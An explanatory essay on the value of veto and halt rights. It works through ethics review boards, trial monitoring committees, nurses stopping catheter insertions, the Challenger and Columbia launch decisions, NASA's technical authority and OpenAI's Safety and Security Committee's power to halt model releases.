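Before researchers at a university or hospital may enrol anyone in an experiment, an ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits. Under *Review by Institution*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, officials of the institution may disapprove a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused. This rule covers federally funded research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, applies the same rule to the trials it oversees, under another part of the Code.

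Within the institution, the board's refusal is final but its approval is not. The board also cannot order anyone to carry out a study, however valuable. The principal is society, meaning the participants and the future patients whom the research may help. The researchers propose studies, the board holds the veto, and the default is that a study does not take place. Because a study must wait for the board's approval, the board strictly has sign-off rather than a right to halt. The distinction matters only if the board might stay silent, and the example below assumes that it examines every proposal.

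### What a refusal is worth

Suppose 90% of proposed studies are good and 10% are bad. Society gains 1 from each good study that goes ahead and loses 4.5 from each bad one. A study that doesn't go ahead is worth 0. With no board, every study goes ahead and the average payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45.

The board reads each proposal and forms an impression of it, *s*, between 0 (alarming) and 1 (reassuring). Good studies tend to make a better impression. The density of *s* is 2*s* for a good study and 2(1 − *s*) for a bad one, as in the model that Garfagnini and colleagues applied to lending. The board stops any study whose *s* is below a cutoff *t*. It then stops a share *t*² of the good studies and lets through a share (1 − *t*)² of the bad ones, so society's payoff is

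0.9(1 − *t*²) − 0.45(1 − *t*)² = 0.45 + 0.9*t* − 1.35*t*².

This is largest at *t* = 1/3, where it equals 0.6. Out of 1,000 proposals, a board with this cutoff stops 100 good studies, worth 100 in total, and 56 bad ones, which would have caused a loss of 250. The refusals do more good than harm overall, but because almost two thirds of them are mistakes, a critic who followed up the refused studies might conclude that the board was far too strict.

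The board may weigh harm more heavily than society does, perhaps because the public blames it for injuries but not for cures that never arrive. For a given impression *s*, the odds that the study is good are 9*s* to 1 − *s*. A board that multiplies the harm by *w* stops the study when 9*s* is less than 4.5*w*(1 − *s*), so its cutoff is *w*/(*w* + 2). If it counts harm double, the cutoff is 1/2 and society's payoff is 0.5625, which is still three quarters of the way from 0.45 to 0.6. If it counts harm four times, the cutoff is 2/3 and the payoff is back to 0.45, the same as with no board. If it weighs harm even more heavily, society is worse off than with no board.

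How much caution society can tolerate from a board depends heavily on the share of proposed studies that are bad. If that share were 15% instead of 10%, the board could weigh harm more than nine times as heavily as society does and still be better than no board.

### When advice would do as well

The institution could instead treat the board as an adviser and make the final decision itself. Suppose it has no evidence of its own and hears only "stop" or "go ahead". From "stop" it learns that *s* is below *t*. If it shares society's values, it compares the benefit of the good studies in that group with the harm of the bad ones:

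0.9*t*² − 0.45(2*t* − *t*²) = 1.35*t*² − 0.9*t*.

This is negative whenever *t* is below 2/3, and the institution then follows the advice. A binding refusal helps society in exactly the same range, because the institution judges as society would whether it is better to drop the studies that the board objects to. The formal right to refuse therefore adds nothing. If the board is so cautious that its cutoff is above 2/3, advice is better than a binding refusal, because the institution ignores the advice.

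The loan officer's advice also led to the same outcome as letting him decide, as long as the bank had no evidence of its own and his bias was not too large.

The board's formal right to refuse matters when the institution cares less about harm than society does. Suppose the institution bears only a third of the harm from a bad study and participants bear the rest, so it counts the harm as 1.5. It then follows the board's advice to stop only if 0.9*t*² is less than 0.15(2*t* − *t*²), which requires a cutoff *t* below 2/7. The best board for society has a cutoff of 1/3, so the institution ignores its advice and approves every study. Society gets 0.45, but would get 0.6 if the board's refusal were binding.

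| Board's weight on harm, relative to society's | Board's cutoff | Good studies it would stop | Bad studies it would stop | Society's payoff, binding refusal | Society's payoff, advice to an institution with society's values | Society's payoff, advice to an institution that counts harm as 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1/5 | 4% | 36% | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Equal | 1/3 | 11% | 56% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
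| Double | 1/2 | 25% | 75% | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.450 |
| Four times | 2/3 | 44% | 89% | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Eight times | 4/5 | 64% | 96% | 0.306 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The careless institution listens only to a board that weighs harm less than 0.8 times as heavily as society does. The ideal board could get it to listen by promising to say "stop" only when *s* was below 2/7. Society would then get 0.597, almost as much as with a binding refusal. But if the board saw an *s* of 0.3, it would believe that the study did more harm than good and would want to break its promise. Garfagnini and colleagues likewise found that an expert whose bias makes the principal stop listening would gain from committing to act as if his bias were milder.

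If the board could prove its findings instead of only announcing a verdict, the institution would choose to stop the worst studies, those with an *s* below 1/7, and society's payoff would be 0.551. Verifiable evidence therefore recovers about two thirds of the value of the formal right to stop studies.

The US rule fits this reasoning because it makes only the board's refusal binding. Officials who care too little about harm cannot push a refused study through. They can turn down an approved study, but they would seldom do so if they relied on the board's judgement, because 95% of the studies that the ideal board approves are good. At that rate, they would refuse only if they counted the harm of a bad study as more than 18. They may also refuse for other reasons, such as cost.

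### The studies that nobody proposes

When the only question is whether a proposed study goes ahead, the board can bring about either outcome by stopping the study or letting it proceed. It would make the same choice if the institution gave it the whole decision, so the right to stop a study is equivalent to full delegation over whatever others propose. The committee in Congress distorted its bills because it had to persuade a floor that knew less. The ethics board doesn't have to persuade anyone, because it already has the evidence and makes the final decision.

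The board has no power over studies that nobody proposes. Suppose researchers could carry out 1,000 studies of the kind described above but propose only 800, because the other 200 concern a cheap drug that no company can profit from. With the ideal cutoff, the board produces a total benefit of 480. If it could also order studies, it would produce 600. The loss would be smaller if the missing studies were mostly bad, and researchers do drop some ideas because they doubt them.

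A strict board can also discourage proposals. The board approves 84% of all studies at a cutoff of 1/3, 70% at 1/2 and 51% at 2/3. If the burden of preparing an application equals 60% of what the study is worth to a researcher, and she can't tell in advance whether the board will like it, she will apply to either of the milder boards but not to the strictest. Society then gets nothing, instead of the 0.45 in the table.

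The equivalence also assumes that each study has only one possible design. In practice researchers choose the dose, the number of participants and the length of the trial, and a board with only a veto would have to accept or reject the whole design. Ethics boards usually have a little more power, since they can make approval conditional on changes.

### Boards that watch a trial in progress

An ethics board does most of its work before a study begins, but the best evidence of how patients will fare comes later. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new treatment. Suppose 20 of 400 patients have had heart attacks. The treatment would look harmless if ten of them were in the treated group and ten in the comparison group, but dangerous if the split were 17 to three. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell which is the case.

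According to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace the agency's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), ethics boards generally see only pooled results. A monitoring committee of outside doctors and at least one statistician is often the only group that sees each arm's results while the trial is running. The FDA strongly recommends such a committee when patients are at risk of death or serious illness, but requires one only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent.

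The committee can recommend that the sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) continue, change or stop it. The sponsor makes the final decision, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary of the draft, *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024). The ethics board can withdraw its approval from a running trial, but it lacks the committee's information, which is the best available.

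Reporting duties partly close this gap. Investigators or sponsors have to tell ethics boards about significant new information, including the monitoring committee's recommendations. The plan for one cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, goes further. Its steering committee, which runs the trial, decides whether to continue. But it must send the monitors' reports to the ethics committee, which can stop the trial, and report any part of their advice it has not followed.

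That plan also sets stopping conditions in advance. The trial ends after the first 80 patients if surgeons have completed the operation in fewer than half of those who received the experimental treatment, or if major complications are at least 20% more common among them. Such conditions help when an institution undervalues harm, because it accepts them before it knows whether they will end its trial.

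The monitors could also try to persuade the sponsor by showing it their evidence, but a sponsor that has seen the results by group can no longer run the rest of the trial without bias. The FDA suggests that monitors give the sponsor only the minimum data it needs to judge a recommendation. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics in patients with viral infections, the steering committee hears only whether the monitors want the trial to continue.

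### Why late advice can be believed

A monitoring committee must also decide when to stop a study, and advice about timing can work better than advice about amounts. In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) studied a principal who must choose when to take a single irreversible step, such as launching a product, and an expert who knows the best moment but would prefer a slightly earlier or later one. The reliability of the expert's advice depends mainly on whether he is biased toward acting early or late.

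The budget example can be turned into one about time. Suppose the sponsor thinks the right moment to stop a trial is equally likely to fall anywhere between month 10 and month 20. Only the monitors know when it is. The sponsor and the monitors both have squared losses, now measured in months, and the sponsor can't bind itself to follow advice.

Suppose first that the monitors want to stop one month later than the sponsor does. They say "continue" until their preferred moment and then say "stop". If they say "stop" in month 15, the sponsor can work out that its own ideal moment was month 14. It can't go back, and waiting would only make matters worse, so it stops at once. The monitors expect this and have no reason to distort their advice. If they are still saying "continue" in month 19, the sponsor knows that its ideal moment lies between months 18 and 20, and it stops without waiting for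 them. This limit matches the cap of 0.9 in the budget example, and the outcome is the same as under optimal delegation.

If the monitors want to stop a month too early, this arrangement no longer works. When they say "stop" in month 14, the sponsor infers that the right moment is month 15 and waits. The monitors then speak sooner, the sponsor discounts their advice further, and eventually the monitors can convey only whether the right moment falls before or after month 17. The sponsor gets no more from continuing advice than from a single report at the start. It would do much better to give the monitors a binding right to stop the trial.

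| Who decides, and how | Sponsor's expected loss if the monitors lean late | Sponsor's expected loss if the monitors lean early |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor stops at month 15 without advice | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Monitors report once, at the start | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Monitors advise throughout | 0.87 | 3.08 |
| Monitors decide | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Monitors decide, within a time limit | 0.87 (sponsor stops at month 19 in any case) | 0.87 (monitors may stop the trial only from month 11) |

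Grenadier and colleagues attach several conditions to the good result for late advice. The expert must prefer only a moderate delay. In this example, a sponsor whose monitors wanted to wait five months too long would ignore them and stop at month 15. The sponsor must know which way the expert leans and by how much, and must be able to hear from him repeatedly, since a late-leaning expert who speaks only once, at the start, has to be as vague as any other. The step must also be impossible to backdate. The expert needs only two messages, "wait" and "act", because the moment he switches conveys everything he knows. By this reasoning, the ATHENIAN rule, which keeps the interim results from the steering committee, need not make the advice less useful.

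In some trials, monitors do tend to advise stopping later than the steering committee would want. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* tested whether patients who had had a brain haemorrhage should restart drugs that prevent blood clots. Its monitors would advise a halt only if they had proof beyond reasonable doubt and evidence likely to change how doctors treat patients. As a guide, they used a difference between the groups of at least three standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 370 comparisons. Even if they looked at the data five times, the probability of a false positive would be below 1.5%. A steering committee that accepted two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 22 comparisons, would want to stop sooner than these monitors, but a committee that wanted as much proof as they did would not.

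The direction of the bias probably depends on why the trial might stop. If the drug appears to work, the company may want to end the trial and start selling, while the monitors hold out for stronger proof. The monitors then tend to stop later than the company would like, and the company can rely on their advice. If the drug appears to be harming patients, the monitors are likely to want to stop sooner than the company does. Under the FDA draft, they should usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and a company that has invested heavily in the drug may want more. Their advice is then least reliable when patients most need it. The FDA makes such advice harder to ignore by recommending that sponsors report every safety recommendation to the agency, as McDermott Will & Emery point out.

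The expert in the model knows the best time to stop from the start, whereas real monitors learn from the results as they come in. The reason late advice is believable, that nobody can stop a trial retroactively, would still hold, but the proof doesn't cover monitors who learn during the trial.

Grenadier and colleagues examined a principal who might discover the truth independently, as a sponsor might when a rival publishes results for a similar drug. An expert who prefers to act late then speaks up sooner, because he gains less by waiting if the principal may act without him. The principal benefits even if that discovery never happens.

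### Nurses who may stop a doctor

A right to halt can cover a single bedside procedure. Intensive care doctors often insert a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Under the guidelines, they should wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, cover the patient with sterile drapes and keep everything that touches the site sterile. Skipping a step saves the doctor a little time, but the patient bears most of the risk.

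*Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes a surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital where a nurse who saw a doctor break a guideline could stop the procedure, except in an emergency. If the doctor did not correct the fault, the nurse was to page the senior physician.

The nurse only had to see that the doctor had skipped a step on a checklist, which did not require knowing more medicine than he did. After being stopped, the doctor corrected the fault and went on to insert the catheter, so an unnecessary stop delayed him by only a few minutes. A veto holder can be much stricter when a mistaken veto does so little harm. In the ethics board example, if stopping a good study lost only a tenth of its value, and a stopped bad study still did no harm, the ideal cutoff would rise from 1/3 to 5/6.

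The unit's rate of bloodstream infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter days (a catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day) in the first quarter of 1998 to zero in the last quarter of 2002. But the right to stop doctors was the last of five changes. The hospital began a training programme in February 1999, and that June the unit introduced a cart holding all the necessary supplies. In June 2001 it added a daily question about whether each catheter could come out, followed by the checklist in November and the right to stop in December. The statistical analysis looked for a change in the trend from early 1999, so it tested the whole programme.

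A cardiac surgery unit at the same hospital received only the training, and its rate also fell, from 5.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days to 1.6. These figures are based on very few cases. The surgical unit averaged about 1,000 catheter days a quarter, so its rate of 11.3 means roughly 11 infections, and the cardiac unit went from about five infections to one or two.

A much larger study has the same problem. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, that adopted a similar package, including the rule that someone should stop a doctor who broke the guidelines. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% reduction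 after adjusting for hospital size and type.

The organisers could not assign units at random, because every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to begin. They also did not measure the effect of each component, and some could have mattered a great deal. When the project began, only 19% of the hospitals put chlorhexidine in their kits for inserting catheters. The organisers wrote to the chief executives, and within six weeks 84% had it in stock.

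Some evidence suggests that a checklist can help even if nobody has the right to stop the doctor. Wichmann, Belmar Campos and colleagues' *Efficacy of introducing a checklist to reduce central venous line associated bloodstream infections* (2018) compared 1,518 catheters that doctors at a university hospital in Hamburg inserted while a nurse filled in a checklist with 2,898 that they inserted without one. The paper's description of the procedure doesn't mention any right to stop the doctor. There were 39 infections in 11,540 catheter days with the checklist and 127 in 21,349 without it, or 3.4 against 5.9 per 1,000 days, a reduction of 43%. The paper prints the lower rate as 3.8, which doesn't match its own counts.

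The reduction was just as large when nurses had left parts of the checklist blank, and at least one nurse seems to have filled it in after the procedure. Wichmann and colleagues suggest that simply knowing about the checklist made people concentrate. But each team decided whether to use one, so the teams that did may have been more careful to begin with. To isolate the effect of the right to stop, researchers would have to give every unit the same checklist and give the right to stop only to some units, chosen at random.

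The Johns Hopkins study offers a small clue about how the veto worked. Before the nurses had it, they secretly observed 26 insertions, and the doctors broke at least one guideline in 38% of them. In the first month of the new rule, which the doctors knew about, nurses had to intervene in 12 of 38 insertions, or 32%. The doctors thus lapsed about as often as before, and the nurses caught the lapses. This differs from the bank loans and other cases in which a veto works mainly by discouraging bad proposals, though deterrence may have grown after the first month.

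The nurses also told Berenholtz and colleagues that the checklist made it easier to speak up. Everyone now expected them to intervene, so they felt an unpleasant encounter with the doctor was less likely.

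## The Challenger launch: a refusal that was withdrawn

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its two booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because of the cold. NASA's managers said they would not overrule Thiokol, but Thiokol withdrew its advice that night.

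The principal was NASA's leadership, acting for the public and the crew. The proposers were project managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters. Thiokol held something close to a veto, and the default if it refused was to delay the launch.

### The evening of 27 January

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by William Rogers, reconstructed the evening from testimony. High winds had forced NASA to call off a launch that day, and forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the new launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the cold would harden the O-rings, which had to seal each joint within a fraction of a second of ignition. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack, and a warm one to shoving in a sponge. On the coldest earlier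 flight, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), more hot gas had leaked past the first ring than on any other flight.

In a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reading of the data but would not launch over its objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, also disputed the data and complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, one that might ground the shuttle until April. He thought only the people with him in Florida had heard that remark.

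Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch again, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. After Kilminster read out their reasons, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Hardy's request, Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it.

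### Why a refusal would probably have held

NASA's review process began with each contractor certifying in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, which is a form of sign-off. But Kilminster had already signed Thiokol's certificate, which did not mention the O-rings, on 9 January. By 27 January the launch would go ahead unless somebody objected, so Thiokol in effect had only a right to halt.

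No rule made Thiokol's objection final, but the people at Marshall treated it as final. Hardy was one of them. Another, the centre's deputy shuttle manager, had told his superior early that evening that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. The launch director, who did not know about the dispute, later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of Thiokol's advice.

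In the models in earlier sections, the proposer cannot argue with the veto holder before a refusal becomes final. Marshall never had to override Thiokol's refusal, because it could ask Thiokol to reconsider.

### The burden of proof

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later.

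The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was that night, when nobody could show whether the joints would hold at 26°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that any proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

If losing the shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a few days' delay, it is worth delaying the launch whenever waiting would avoid a risk of disaster greater than 0.1%. The cutoff is the harm of the delay divided by the harm of the disaster. Managers who launch unless the engineers can show a 90% chance of disaster are therefore treating the delay as nine tenths as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

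A similar confusion occurred the next morning over ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, feared that the ice might strike it. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. They told NASA that Rockwell could not assure it was safe to fly. NASA's shuttle programme manager took this as a reservation, because Rockwell had not asked him to stop the launch.

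The statement "we cannot assure you that it is safe" is a refusal if the launch needs the expert's sign-off, but it lets the launch proceed if the expert only has a right to halt it. The Commission found Rockwell's advice about the ice ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that the launch was unsafe. The ice played no part in the accident.

### Was the evidence too weak to justify a refusal?

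Marshall's managers had reasonable objections to the engineers' case. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. In two tests at 30°F an O-ring had sealed in time, though in a test device rather than a real joint. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The limit of 53°F was only the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. If contractors had refused every launch in untried conditions, the shuttle would seldom have flown. As the example of the ethics board showed, an overcautious veto holder can do more harm than having no veto at all.

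Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, warns against judging such decisions by their results, because a company can take a reasonable risk and still lose. But the launch looks like a poor decision even given what people knew at the time. Suppose a manager thought there was a one in ten chance that the engineers were right about the cold, and that a cold launch had a 30% chance of disaster if they were right and a 1% chance if they were wrong. The cold launch then carried a 3.9% risk of disaster, which waiting for warmer weather would have cut to 1%. Waiting was the better choice if the disaster was more than about 35 times as bad as the delay.

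Marshall's evidence was weak too. Mulloy relied on the shuttle's 24 successful flights, but even if each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 38%. None of those flights had launched with seals colder than 53°F.

The engineers could also have made a stronger case from the data they had. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had come back with damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte has argued that the decision would probably have been different if Thiokol had presented the results for every flight.

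How long a refusal lasts also affects how much evidence it needs. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. By 8:45 it was proposing a minimum temperature, which Mulloy treated as a rule for every later flight. The engineers' evidence justified a short delay, even if it was too thin for a rule that might ground the shuttle for the rest of the winter. A stop that causes little disruption needs little evidence, as with the nurses who could interrupt a catheter insertion. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he believed anyone had approved the booster.

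### Depending on the party you refuse

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, treats the Commission's account as an interpretation, though one that has dominated discussion of the accident. Nobody can be sure of the four managers' motives. But a company that sells to NASA has an obvious reason not to disappoint it, and in a formal model, such a reason can make a veto useless.

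*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) studies a trader who chooses between two assets and a risk manager who approves or refuses her choice. Suppose that, on the evidence available to both, the safer asset has a 70% chance of success and the riskier one 30%. The trader gets a bonus if her asset succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. If she decided alone, she would choose the riskier asset whenever its bonus was more than about 2.3 times the safer asset's.

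Now suppose the risk manager has a veto and earns the same bonus whichever asset succeeds. He approves a purchase if his expected bonus exceeds the cost of the capital it ties up. That cost varies, and he learns it only after she has chosen. If all levels of cost are equally likely, he is 2.3 times as likely to approve the safer asset. She will then propose the riskier one only if her bonus for it is more than 5.4 times as large, which is over twice the ratio required without his veto.

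But if his bonus for the riskier asset is larger in the same proportion as hers, the limit falls back to 2.3. He still refuses some purchases, but she makes the same choice she would make if he had no veto.

Equal bonuses do not guarantee the risk manager's independence either, because the trader may be able to reward him for saying yes. Landier and colleagues, who give the example of a career on the trading floor, show that such rewards defeat the veto in more cases when the trader gains much more than the risk manager from the riskier asset. Thiokol's hope of future business with NASA could have worked the same way. However, the model doesn't explain everything about that evening, because its risk manager knows no more than the trader about which asset will succeed. Thiokol's engineers did know more, but they did not make the decision.

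### The people who knew and the people who signed

Boisjoly testified that nobody asked him to help write the final recommendation. He disagreed with parts of it but believed that managers had the right to decide for themselves after hearing an engineer. NASA therefore learned from Kilminster's signature that Thiokol approved the launch, but not that its engineers still objected. At about 5 a.m., Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried but that the matter was resolved, and saw the signed fax. He later said he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed it.

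Marshall also had its own formal safeguard, but the same person could impose it and lift it. After seal damage in 1985, Mulloy had placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which meant it could not fly until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

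### What the Columbia investigators found

In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

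The Board also found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the programmes they checked. After Challenger, NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work and could decide how much of it to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme on safety and also reviewed its safety for headquarters, so he was expected to judge his own work. NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the safety staff were largely silent during Columbia's last flight.

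In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any of them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this imperfect, but agreed that such a body needed the power to halt preparations. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The Board wanted NASA to have a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again.

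Besides protecting a right to halt, this arrangement would put the burden of proof on the programme, which would have to persuade the authority before departing from a standard. The authority would also write the standards, and so choose the default. Mulloy could not then have waived his own constraint. As Warwick reported in *Flight International*, board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

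The Board supported its proposal with examples from outside NASA. The US Navy keeps technical authority over its nuclear reactors separate from programme management, and had run them for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force launches checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the Navy also trains its staff exceptionally well, and the Air Force and commercial companies may have flown different rockets.

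### How NASA separates the roles

NASA adopted the idea for all its space flight programmes, not just the shuttle. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. In rules that took effect in December 2024, NASA (2024) calls the separation between the managers who run programmes and the offices responsible for these subjects the cornerstone of its governance. The rules also include a formal process for dissent, with a faster route for taking urgent disagreements to higher officials. Such a route could have taken the engineers' objections past the manager who signed.

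Technical authority can be kept separate from programme management even when one person holds both roles. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* allows an engineer with technical authority to manage a programme's systems engineering as well. But that engineer may not make the decisions on a board that sets or waives requirements, because "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". Lund held both roles at Thiokol without any such restriction, and Mason could ask him to switch from one to the other.

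The 2024 rules apply to most contractors only to the extent that their contracts specify. So an engineer in Boisjoly's position today would have a right to use NASA's dissent process only if the company's contract provided for it.

NASA also has an outside adviser without a veto, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026), the panel was preparing in October 2026 to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon. NASA's administrator can reject the recommendation. As with the ethics board, advice can replace a veto only if the administrator weighs the danger much as the panel does.

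## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: the power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, like NASA's safety panel, began by giving advice that others could reject. Seventeen months later, under agreements with two states, it could halt the release of any OpenAI model.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, including the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. The company is the proposer and the committee is the veto holder. If the committee halts a release, the default is that customers don't get the model. The principal is the public. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

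### From recommendations to a power to halt

In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a committee "responsible for making recommendations to the full Board" (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, a director, chaired it. The other members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior staff, among them the heads of the teams that tested models for danger. Altman and the staff were therefore advising the board on their own work.

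After a 90-day review, the board made the committee independent of management. Altman and the staff members left the committee, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board would together have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The committee would also approve the framework setting the criteria for a launch, and the company's leaders would brief it on the safety tests of major models.

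In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the fullest version of these conditions, gives the Safety and Security Committee authority to "require mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

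The terms also bar the committee's chair from being a director of the company, but the chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But they made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and it cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

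### Why requiring safeguards is more than a veto

With only a veto, the committee would have to accept the company's plan for a release or stop it. Because it can also require mitigations, it can allow a release on terms the company did not propose, such as stricter limits on who may use the model for security research. However, neither agreement lets it order the release of a model the company has shelved.

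The value of the extra power depends on what the committee knows. Suppose we measure a release by how widely it makes a model available, from 0 for no release to 1 for the widest release that could ever be prudent. The prudent level is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The company knows this level and always wants to go 0.1 further. The committee wants exactly the prudent level. Both have squared losses, as in the budget example.

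If the committee also knows the prudent level, a veto alone achieves little. A committee that thinks 0.5 is prudent would rather accept 0.6 than have no release, so the company gets what it wants except when the prudent level is below 0.1. If the committee can also require safeguards, it can cut the 0.6 back to 0.5 and lose nothing.

If the committee doesn't know the prudent level, the power to cut the company's proposals can backfire, as it can for the House under an open rule. The company expects cuts, so it asks for more, and its proposals become less informative. A committee with only a veto would approve 0.6 even after working out that 0.5 was prudent, so the company would have no reason to exaggerate.

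| What the committee knows and may do | Expected loss, company's bias 0.1 | Expected loss, company's bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No committee, company decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Uninformed, may only halt | 0.011 | 0.108 |
| Uninformed, may also require safeguards | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Informed, may only halt | 0.009 | 0.072 |
| Informed, may also require safeguards | 0 | 0 |

The figures for an uninformed committee assume the most informative equilibrium. When the bias is small, an uninformed committee does best to leave the details of a release alone. When the bias is 0.3, it does better to ignore the company's proposals and set the level at 0.5 itself. Nobody has measured the bias of a company that is racing its competitors. The rule that directors must consider only the mission should reduce that bias if they follow it. An informed committee does better with the wider power at either bias,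 so the committee gains most from that power if it can find out the facts for itself.

The approval right could be stronger still if it requires the committee to sign off on decisions, rather than only letting it halt them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The public therefore can't tell which of the company's actions need the committee's approval.

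### Two formal delays

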